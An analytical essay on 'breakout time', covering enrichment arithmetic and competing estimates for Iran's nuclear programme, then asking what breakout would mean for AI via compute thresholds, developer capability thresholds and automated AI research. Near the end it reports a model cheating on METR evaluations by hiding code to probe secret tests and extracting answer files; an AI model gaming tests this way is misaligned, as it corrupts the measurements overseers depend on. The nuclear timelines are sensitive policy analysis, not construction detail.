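The 65 days in the top left corner fit the two to three months that analysts usually gave for Iran before the deal, but partly by luck. Iran had about as many IR-1s idle as running. With all 18,000 or so running, the ideal formula gives only about five weeks. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, counted the idle machines and still arrived at 2.2 months, because they also allowed for the inefficiency of real cascades. The same inefficiency helps explain how nine months under the deal became about 12.

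### What the ideal formula leaves out

The value function gives the minimum work needed to separate the isotopes, but Bernstein notes that the actual work is quite different. To come close to the minimum, a plant needs the right number of machines at every stage, so that gas streams of different concentrations never mix. A cascade built for reactor fuel has the wrong shape for producing bomb material, and its operators have two main ways to deal with this.

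Operators can enrich uranium further without changing the piping by feeding the product back into the same kind of cascade, which is called batch recycling. In Glaser's simulation, a cascade that normally produces 3.5 per cent enriched uranium raises it to 16.3 per cent on the next pass, and another pass at a lower flow rate raises it to 91 per cent. The cascade reaches a steady state within days on each pass. Alternatively, operators can reconnect the centrifuges into cascades designed for higher enrichment, which takes longer to start but wastes less uranium.

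The better method depends on how much enriched uranium a state has. For each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, Glaser found that batch recycling uses 90 kilograms of 3.5 per cent feed, while the connected cascades use 32. This difference may not matter to a state with many tons, and batch recycling would then be slightly faster even without counting the time saved on plumbing. But the 203 kilograms of uranium that the deal allowed would produce little more than two kilograms by batch recycling. Starting from natural uranium, batch recycling needs 387 SWU per kilogram, more than twice the 165 of the connected cascades. The limit on the stock therefore removed most of the benefit of the quickest method, as well as some stored work.

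Mouginot, Mummah and Wilson (2018), in *Modeling JCPOA Breakout Using Cyclus*, simulated what would happen if Iran fed enriched uranium back into the cascades the deal allowed, assuming the cascades were ideal for making 3.67 per cent uranium. They tried three models of how the centrifuges would behave with the unfamiliar feed. The cascades produced between 40 and 80 per cent as much highly enriched uranium as purpose-built ones would, and took roughly eight to 15 months to make a significant quantity. The official estimate of 12 months is well inside that range, but the range is wide given that everyone knows the number and type of centrifuges.

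Centrifuge breakdowns and wasted uranium also lengthen breakout time. Centrifuges spin fast enough to destroy themselves if something goes wrong, and Kemp notes that some may crash while technicians work on the cascades. Shaping the metal for a bomb wastes some uranium, so a cautious state might want to start with more than the minimum.

Installing more centrifuges, by contrast, shortens breakout time. The ideal example assumes a constant capacity of 4,500 SWU a year, but a state that has given up on the deal has no reason to leave its spare centrifuges in storage. *Coming Up Short*, written during later US-Iran talks, models this month by month. Iran starts with 5,000 SWU a year and 300 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium, and adds two cascades of about 170 IR-1s every month. It takes seven months to accumulate the 1,000 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium needed for one bomb, and just under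 two more to enrich this to 90 per cent. The total is about nine months, or closer to a year once the time to reconfigure the cascades is included. The model seems to count the 300 kilograms of gas as 300 kilograms of uranium, and correcting this would add about a month.

Which machines Iran reinstalls matters even more. Under the deal Iran had about 1,000 centrifuges of a newer model, the IR-2m, in storage. Kemp estimated that each would yield about 4.7 SWU a year, so together they could do slightly more enrichment than the 5,060 permitted IR-1s. Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 12.4 months under the deal if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, but seven to eight months if it also reinstalled the IR-2ms over the first three months. They report that the US Department of Energy assumed Iran would reinstall only IR-1s.

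That assumption is hard to reconcile with a definition of breakout time based on full effort. A state in a hurry would presumably want to use its best machines, and Iran did put a cascade of IR-2ms back into use in 2019, early in its violations of the deal. Iran arguably had little experience of running these machines in large numbers and might have struggled with them. But the headline figure of a year depended on a judgement about these machines, which was seldom mentioned in the public debate.

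Better machines also explain why the deal's original limits would achieve less today. *Coming Up Short* repeats its calculation with those limits but assumes that Iran can install six cascades a month, with each machine yielding about 6 SWU a year. The breakout time falls to four or five months. Even if Iran began with no centrifuges installed and no enriched uranium, the breakout time would be only six or seven months. Both results assume that Iran still has the new machines or can make them quickly, which may no longer be true after attacks on its factories.

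### The choice of 25 kilograms

Analysts often use a figure of 25 kilograms, but they differ on whether it refers to uranium-235 or to weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Kemp's charts, which the physicist Steve Fetter prepared, use this standard. Albright and Burkhard instead use 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235 if it is exactly 90 per cent enriched.

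The IAEA's amount takes 11 per cent more work. In the natural-uranium example, it raises the time from 346 days to 384, so two analysts who agree about all of Iran's centrifuges could still disagree about whether Iran is less than a year from breakout. With feed enriched to 60 per cent, the difference is only one day.

Neither amount is a physical minimum. The Washington Institute notes that a weapon can use somewhat less than a significant quantity if large amounts of high explosive compress the uranium. The significant quantity is best seen as a convention that makes estimates comparable, as long as they all use the same one.

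### The "credible worst case"

Including every possible difficulty in the calculation gives a long and reassuring breakout time, while including none gives a time too short for any real plant to achieve. The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and Burkhard worked on their estimates, tries to avoid both extremes by estimating a realistic minimum time for Iran to produce its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. It also calls this a "credible worst-case estimate".

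The Institute starts with the ideal formula, then lengthens the result to match detailed computer simulations it ran with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. It allows for breakage, poorly matched cascades and other known inefficiencies. It doesn't allow for all the further problems and delays that Iran's programme has suffered, because Iran might do better next time. At the other extreme, it rules out scenarios that contradict what outsiders know about the programme.

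The Institute's estimate for late February 2020, when Iran had already exceeded the deal's limits, left out uranium enriched to less than 2 per cent, because using it would have meant modifying the cascades for little gain. It also left out the advanced centrifuges at Iran's pilot plant, but included the stored IR-2ms. The greatest uncertainty was how enriched the rest of the uranium was. The estimated breakout time was 3.1 months if most of it was at 4.5 per cent and Iran needed no time to set up, and 4.6 months if all of it was at 3.5 per cent and setting up took about three weeks.

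Part of this gap arises because Iran had enough enriched gas at 4.5 per cent but would not have had enough at 3.5 per cent. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about 900 kilograms of gas at 4.5 per cent and 1,250 kilograms at 3.5 per cent, and Iran had about 1,100 kilograms that the Institute considered usable. At 3.5 per cent, it would have had to make up the shortfall from natural uranium, which needs an additional enrichment step.

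Albright and Burkhard then averaged the two results to get an estimate of 3.8 months. They argue that a realistic worst case is a sensible way to express risk when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. That seems right, but their estimate averages two cases instead of using the worse one. A government that wanted to know whether it could respond in time should have planned for the shorter result, 3.1 months.

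## Why estimates for the same country differ

Between 2023 and 2025, officials and experts gave estimates of how close Iran was to a bomb that ranged from less than a week to more than a year and a half. Most of these estimates were compatible because they used different end points or assumed different starting points, but a few did conflict. Since June 2025, outsiders have known so little about Iran's starting point that any new estimate has to rest on assumptions about it.

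### From bomb material to an arsenal

Breakout estimates usually end when a country has enough material for one bomb. The next possible end point is a crude device, which can explode but is too big for a missile. A tested weapon comes later still. A test would show that the design works, but foreign intelligence services and the global network of monitoring stations would very likely detect it. A deliverable warhead also has to be small and light enough for a missile, and a small arsenal requires several warheads and several times as much uranium.

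Thielmann's "effective breakout" measures the time to a credible arsenal, the last of these end points. USIP's *Iran's Effective Breakout* summarises his argument that the usual definition leaves out the steps needed to build and deploy even one weapon, and doesn't account for Iran's practical need for more than one. A state that wants several bombs needs more uranium, so its attempt takes longer and inspectors have more chances to notice it. Thielmann therefore wanted negotiators to combine limits on enrichment with stronger monitoring, so that Iran would see the whole attempt as too risky.

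Whether an arsenal is the right end point depends on how much a single crude bomb would change. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that one bomb would make Iran the tenth nuclear-armed state, whether Iran announced it with an underground test or let the news leak. Other governments would then have to guess how soon a missile warhead might follow. This view seems more realistic than treating one bomb as worthless. Effective breakout is a good measure of the military power a state could gain, but a government that waited for an arsenal before responding would probably respond too late.

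### Days, months and years

In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, testified that Iran would need "several months to produce an actual nuclear weapon". Two later estimates were shorter, but they covered only the time needed to produce the nuclear material. Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave breakout time as "one or two weeks" on 19 July 2024, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated that producing enough for one bomb would take "probably less than one week". The Milley and DIA figures appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), and JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) quotes Blinken.

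In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, independent experts Lincy and Milhollin (2025) estimated how long Iran would need to produce the material for five bombs, the number it had aimed for when it began weapons work decades earlier. They thought it might need about a week if it used its known plants and existing stock. A secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, starting from natural uranium, would need four months to produce the material for the first bomb and 20 months for all five.

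The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) cited Albright's view that Iran might be able to detonate a crude device within six months of starting. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought 15 days would be enough. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* compares Mossad's estimate with the American view that a deliverable weapon would take at least three months, and attributes much of the gap to the different end points.

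| Date | Whose estimate | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Milley | An actual nuclear weapon | Several months |
| July 2024 | Blinken | Material for one bomb | One or two weeks |
| February 2025 | Albright, cited by FDD | A crude device | Six months |
| May 2025 | DIA | Material for one bomb | Probably less than a week |
| June 2025 | Lincy and Milhollin | Material for five bombs, from known plants and stocks | About a week |
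| June 2025 | Lincy and Milhollin | Material for five bombs, from natural uranium at a secret plant | 20 months |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence, cited by CSIS | A deliverable weapon | At least three months |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | Mossad, cited by CSIS | A crude device | 15 days |

News reports often misstate an estimate's end point. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reports on an analysis of how long Iran would need to produce the weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A State Department official had estimated in 2022 that the other work on a bomb would take Iran about a year, so by that estimate the headline's figure was too short by most of a year.

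Different end points explain only some of the variation in the table. Albright and Mossad both estimated the time to a crude device, yet one figure is about 12 times the other. Mossad may have assumed, as the IAEA does in its conversion times, that Iran had already prepared everything except the uranium core. American figures for a finished weapon fell from about a year in 2022 to Milley's "several months" in 2023. Milley did not explain his assumptions, so it is hard to tell whether Iran had made progress or he had assumed something different from the earlier estimate.

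Estimates also differ in whether they assume the steps happen one after another or at the same time. When the nuclear deal was concluded in 2015, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need a year to make the material and a year for the other work. They assumed Iran could do both at once, so their total was one year instead of two. By 2022 Iran could have made the material in as little as a week, so breakout time had fallen by some 98 per cent. The time to a finished weapon had hardly changed, because the other work would still have taken about a year.

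The warning other countries could expect had shrunk a great deal. Under the deal, if Iran had raced to build a bomb using its known plants, it would have had to enrich uranium for most of the year, in front of inspectors. By 2022, it could have spent the year making the bomb's other parts, which Lincy and Milhollin say a state can do on a laboratory scale, and left the enrichment until the last week.

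Estimates can also differ in when the count starts. In Thielmann's account of the common definition, it starts when other countries recognise that a dash is under way, rather than when the state decides on one. This makes little difference if breakout takes a year and inspectors notice quickly. But if Iran needed one week and inspectors took two to notice, which was Heinonen's rough worst case for an open dash, Iran would finish before the count started.

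### Iran's unknown starting point

Until June 2025, the estimates at least began from similar data, because the IAEA regularly reported how much enriched uranium Iran had. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but Iran has not let them return to the bombed ones.

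The IAEA has therefore lost continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the location and amount of nuclear material. Its last estimate of Iran's stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. In a restricted report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency said it could not verify where this uranium was or what state it was in. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

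To restore the record, the inspectors would have to return, find the uranium, measure it and compare the result with the last figures from before the bombing. By the calculation for the 2015 deal, about 38 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is enough for one bomb, which is less than 9 per cent of the missing stock. If they found a shortfall of that size, they would have to work out whether the strikes had scattered the uranium or Iran had taken it.

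Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to the November report, as described in Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he believed that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the same complex.

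Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that when Grossi addressed the IAEA's board on 18 November, Iran had still told the agency nothing about the state of its declared material and facilities, apart from information about Bushehr. Three days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

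Outsiders had begun to lose track of the centrifuges much earlier. Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to data from its centrifuge factories in February 2021 and had the agency's monitoring equipment there removed in June 2022. A speaker in the Institute for Science and International Security's *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025) said that the strikes had put more than 20,000 centrifuges out of operation. But Iran Watch's *Nuclear Strikes on Iran* notes that Iran may have moved equipment before the attacks or be storing parts at sites the IAEA doesn't know about. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, but this doesn't rule out centrifuges at undiscovered sites.

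### A conditional estimate

Breakout time can still be useful here if the analyst gives one figure for each set of conditions. The two main unknowns are whether Iran can recover its enriched uranium and whether it has working centrifuges.

Suppose it has four working cascades of 170 IR-6s, the most powerful machines it had in its production plants. Lincy and Milhollin assume that each IR-6 does 6.6 SWU a year, so the four cascades would do about 4,500. That is as much as all 5,060 IR-1s that the 2015 deal let Iran use, so the times calculated for the deal apply again. With only one cascade, every time is four times as long:

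| Uranium Iran can use | Four cascades | One cascade | No working centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% stock | 9 days | 36 days | No weapons-grade uranium, but possibly a crude bomb |
| Only the 20% stock | 36 days | About 5 months | Nothing until Iran builds centrifuges |
| Only natural uranium | 346 days | 3.8 years | Nothing until Iran builds centrifuges |

These are the times needed to produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium under ideal conditions. They exclude the time needed to dig out the stock, set up the cascades and build the bomb. The natural-uranium row is probably the most optimistic for Iran, because Iran would also need to turn the uranium into gas, and the strikes damaged its ability to do that.

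The top right entry is awkward because, according to Lincy and Milhollin, Iran could use its 60 per cent uranium without further enrichment in a "gun-type" bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Such a bomb would be larger and heavier than the design Iran worked on, but it would not need a test. Destroying every centrifuge would therefore not rule out a bomb if Iran could still reach that uranium.

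The table also helps reconcile claims that seem contradictory. In February 2026 the American envoy Steve Witkoff warned that Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb (The Washington Times, 2026). His estimate is close to the top left entry, so it could be right only if Iran could quickly access its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and had hundreds of centrifuges ready to run.

American intelligence agencies were using a later end point. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program*, by Slattery, Landay and Banco in The Express Tribune, reports that before the 2025 strikes the agencies thought Iran could make the material and build a bomb in around three to six months. After the strikes they raised this to between nine months and a year, and the estimate had not changed by May 2026, two months into the new war. The reporters' sources were anonymous,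 and the agencies have not published the assumptions behind the estimate.

The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Reconstitution Options* suggests that assessments of how far the attacks set Iran back differed mainly because they used different benchmarks for a rebuilt programme. Before the strikes Iran was running more than a hundred cascades, and CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* predicts that restoring them all would take a great deal of time and resources. But a single cascade could make enough material for a bomb in five weeks if Iran could use its stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium. An estimate that the industry will take years to recover therefore does not imply that a bomb is years away.

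Know-how is the hardest part of the starting point to quantify. State Department officials thought that even a full return to the 2015 limits would no longer give a breakout time of a year, because Iran had since learned to run better centrifuges. Israel tried to reverse some of this learning by killing scientists, but nobody has a good way to convert the lost expertise into months of breakout time. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, claimed at least 14 scientists were killed, and argues that their unwritten expertise will be difficult to replace.

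### Is the measure still worth using?

The most familiar criticism of breakout time is that it leaves out intent. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Two months later, the DIA estimated Iran's breakout time at less than a week. Both assessments could be correct, but a government that heard only the second might well conclude that it had to act at once.

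The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that if officials treat breakout time as the window for intervention, they may come to believe that they must stop a state before it has the material for one bomb, and use this to justify an attack. The association expected that an attack would only delay Iran's programme and might persuade Iran's leaders that they needed a bomb. FDD made the opposing argument in its February 2025 memo, saying that Iran might move its uranium to fortified secret sites and finish a bomb before Western governments could take effective action, so their time to intervene was shrinking.

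Israel attacked four months later. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented no intelligence suggesting an imminent threat, and that Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. It is hard to know how much the short breakout time influenced the decision. Supporters of the strikes can fairly answer that proof might have come too late, since Iran could have delayed enrichment until the final week.

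If the American estimates are right, the 2025 strikes added roughly six months to the time Iran would need for a bomb. But Iran has since refused to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, and the IAEA can no longer account for a stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium large enough for about 11 bombs. The estimated time is now longer but much less certain, so governments that have to plan for the worst case may not be better off.

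A different criticism is that the 12-month figure for the 2015 deal left out secret plants. Acton points out that Iran was building a large underground plant at Natanz when outsiders exposed its secret work in 2002, and that it later began another near Qom, which it declared only in 2009 as Western intelligence agencies were about to reveal it. He proposed letting inspectors take environmental samples from any publicly accessible place in Iran, monitor the non-nuclear materials used to make centrifuge feedstock, and interview scientists without minders present.

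Better centrifuges have since strengthened this criticism. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that 3,000 IR-2ms would fit into about 32,000 square feet, roughly twice the ice surface of a professional hockey rink. Iran could also divide them among three smaller buildings.

Some critics objected more to the dominance of breakout time than to the measure. *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on “Breakout” Alone*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in July 2014, asked why it had become "the one defining metric of a good deal". The paper predicted that, with unimpeded inspections, other governments would learn almost at once if Iran decided to make a bomb. This was probably too optimistic about work on the device itself, and Iran withdrew its consent to the wider inspections in 2021. Limits on material and machines are valuable partly because they continue to slow a dash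 for a bomb for some time after inspectors have left.

In September 2021 a State Department official gave the Congressional Research Service a more modest defense of breakout time, calling it "a useful metric to help quantify" negotiating goals and a framework for negotiating technical limits on enrichment. For this purpose the figure has to show which limits add the most time, but it doesn't have to be very accurate or predict what Iran will do.

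It does this fairly well even when some of its inputs are wrong. If a bomb took 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium instead of 25, all the times in the conditional table would fall by a fifth, but their order would stay the same. For any given number of cascades, removing Iran's 60 per cent stock would still quadruple the time if the 20 per cent stock remained, and removing both would lengthen it almost fortyfold.

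The ranking can change with the route, so analysts need to calculate it separately for known and secret plants. Closing centrifuges at Natanz lengthens an open dash but does not slow a secret plant that has its own machines. Removing the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent helps in both cases. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that a secret plant supplied from Iran's more highly enriched stocks could produce enough material for a bomb in days or weeks, but would need months if it started from natural uranium. Acton was right that negotiators could make some concessions on the number of declared centrifuges in return for better access, but the same calculation suggests that they should concede very little on the stock of enriched uranium.

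## What would count as breakout in AI

The case for using breakout time in AI depends on five premises. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, each held reasonably well for an open attempt by Iran to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb at its known plants.

1. Development needs a scarce input that governments can control.
2. Everyone knows the end point at which the count stops.
3. Outsiders can verify the starting point.
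4. They can estimate how fast a violator would progress.
5. Other governments can respond before the violator finishes.

Analysts have yet to agree on the endpoint for measuring breakout time in AI. For Iran, they know the endpoint, though nobody outside the country has been able to verify the starting point since its plants were bombed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. One of the questions is how long an actor would need to reach a particular AI capability from various starting points, which cannot be answered until someone specifies the capability.

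### Chips and enriched uranium

Training a leading AI model requires a great many advanced chips, much as building a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) bases its comparison of the two technologies on this shared need for finite physical inputs. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

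Large data centres are hard to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster as an industrial installation with thousands of chips, heavy power use and its own cooling and networks. Daley adds that its operators could produce records of how they used it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) studies three types of nuclear agreement as models for AI and concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on AI would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have successfully managed.

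Chips correspond to centrifuges. Model weights come closest to a stock of enriched uranium, since both store work already done. The match is poor, though, because a developer can copy its weights and start any number of projects from them, while uranium put into a bomb is used up.

Cutting Iran's stock of enriched uranium lengthened its breakout time about as much as cutting its centrifuges did. In AI, governments could similarly order a company to delete its private weights or lock them up, but for open-weight models they could only cut computing capacity.

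Computing capacity is harder to cut than Iran's enrichment capacity was. The negotiators in 2015 knew roughly how many centrifuges Iran had, but companies had sold AI chips around the world for years before anyone proposed counting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would use supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence to find existing chips. Control over TSMC affects only new chips, and training runs don't use up old ones, so a ban on sales would leave today's capacity in place until the hardware wore out.

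Many critics think that AI's civilian uses make the comparison with nuclear weapons hopeless. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that nuclear technology is specialized and has visible infrastructure, while civilian and military AI look almost identical and are used throughout the economy. The American think tank NIPP calls it a category error to treat a general-purpose technology as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap.

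The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so civilian use alone cannot be the decisive difference between nuclear technology and AI. Vaynman and Volpe have a better argument, which concerns what inspectors would learn. An inspector at a nuclear power plant finds out little about a country's conventional forces, but one at a data centre might discover how a company trains its best models or which buildings serve the military. A limit on the supply of new chips would not require that kind of access, which governments have good reason to refuse.

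Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American restrictions on chip exports. This is hard to reconcile with TSMC's 90 per cent share, but both claims can be true if export controls do restrict the supply of chips and developers can do more than expected with the chips they have. The first premise would then be true of new advanced chips but much weaker for chips already sold. This does not settle how many chips a dangerous model needs, which depends on what counts as dangerous.

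### A training-compute threshold

The IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235, 25 kilograms, is a practical convention. It is the same for every state, inspectors can weigh the material, and no state can change the figure for its own benefit. AI has no equivalent. The nearest substitute is an amount of training compute, because it is also a single number.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Daley considers a milder agreement between the United States and China, in which each would declare in advance any run above a chosen size and let the other monitor it.

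To estimate the size of a run, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve and the length of the run. Suppose that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves half of that:

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
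| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours |

The time in the bottom row is too short, because developers cannot divide a small training run efficiently among so many chips. Even so, a company with a large data centre could cross the upper threshold within about a day. The threshold therefore gives useful warning only if others are already monitoring the chips. The draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

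A more basic weakness is that nothing in particular happens at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models, so if 10²⁴ FLOP were the end point, everyone who had downloaded one of them would have reached it. The draft treaty acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and it suggests a low figure because setting the threshold too high could be so harmful.

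The number is better understood as a limit set below the dangerous level, like the Iran deal's cap on enrichment at 3.67 per cent. But while an analyst can calculate how much separative work remains between 3.67 per cent and weapons-grade uranium, nobody can say how much compute separates a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP from a dangerous one.

The relation between compute and capability also changes over time. Better algorithms could let a permitted training run produce the result that the threshold was supposed to prevent. Daley adds that reasoning models, which do more computation while they work on an answer, can gain abilities without a new training run. He defends the compute threshold only as a warning indicator, since a large run is visible before the model is finished. That is a sensible use, but a much weaker claim than the one analysts make for 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

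### A developer's own danger threshold

AI companies have tried to define the dangerous abilities directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and promises "thresholds we can measure". A model reaches Critical, the higher of the two cybersecurity thresholds, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

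On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During this test Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and it turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

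This is strong evidence of a very capable model. It is less clear that the model meets a definition that refers to "many" systems, because the expert tests OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. Someone had to judge that this was enough, and later results suggest the judgement was reasonable. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a specialised model released on 5 November helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

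Any countdown for AI is difficult because a developer may learn only afterwards that its model has crossed a capability threshold, and outsiders would presumably learn later still. OpenAI had full access to its own model and still took 25 days to move its assessment from "cannot rule out" to "reached". If Astra already had the ability on 7 August, OpenAI confirmed this at least 25 days after the model crossed the threshold. An inspector, by contrast, can weigh uranium and see a state approach 25 kilograms.

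OpenAI says that its cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra also meets the Critical threshold and matches Astra on a test of professional work at a tenth of the price per token. By late October, OpenAI had released Terra to all its paying individual users, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company launched a successor to Astra in mid-November.

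Another weakness is that each company writes and revises its own thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models neared the limits, although the company was still using the April 2025 definition of Critical when it released Terra. Google DeepMind (2025) has its own "critical capability levels", and added a new kind of level in April 2026. An arms-control agreement that relied on such thresholds would be a little like a nuclear agreement that let Iran set the significant quantity. Self-assessment still has some value, since OpenAI's own verdict led it to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

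Biological thresholds are harder to test, because evaluators cannot ask a model to help make a real weapon and see whether the weapon works. They have to infer the danger from safer tasks and expert judgement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold, but said in the same assessment that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A government might reasonably consider that capability dangerous enough already.

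### AI that automates AI research

Breakout could also be defined as the point at which AI does much of the work of improving AI. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before this point because they fear that such systems could lead to rapid and uncontrollable gains. Of the possible end points for AI, this is the most like having enough material for a bomb, because it would put a developer within reach of something worse.

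OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique published online, explains that OpenAI's Critical level includes progress between model generations at five times the usual pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is twice the usual pace. The critique objects that OpenAI's threshold would be reached too late, after about three years' worth of progress. At five times the usual pace, seven months bring almost three years of ordinary progress. OpenAI also does not define a "generational improvement" or say how long "several months" is, and its report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators for this category.

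As a replacement, the critique proposes halting when a model's "time horizon" reaches two months. The time horizon is a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This sounds like a better end point, because an independent body could measure it and everyone could watch it rise.

Cheating can make a model's time horizon very hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its draft answers to find out about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how evaluators score such runs, since counting them as failures shortens it and counting them as successes lengthens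 it. Depending on the scoring, METR's estimates for the model were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

The proposed red line of two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol had covered about 3 per cent, about 20 per cent or more than 80 per cent of the distance to it, depending on how the same observations are interpreted. That range is wider than any produced from a single set of observations in the disputes over Iran's centrifuges.

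Researchers can also try to measure the acceleration itself. In September, METR (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, but the test was limited to ten working days and five tasks, and it was not designed to check any of the company's thresholds. A later investigation had much deeper access. The commentator Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI probably explained most of the increase.

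Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the investigation that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That may be right, but the uncertainty range includes values above and below that threshold, which is a factor of two. The whole range is below the factor of five in OpenAI's rule. Anthropic may therefore have passed the end point by its own definition while still being well short of it by OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot examine all the evidence because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its progress.

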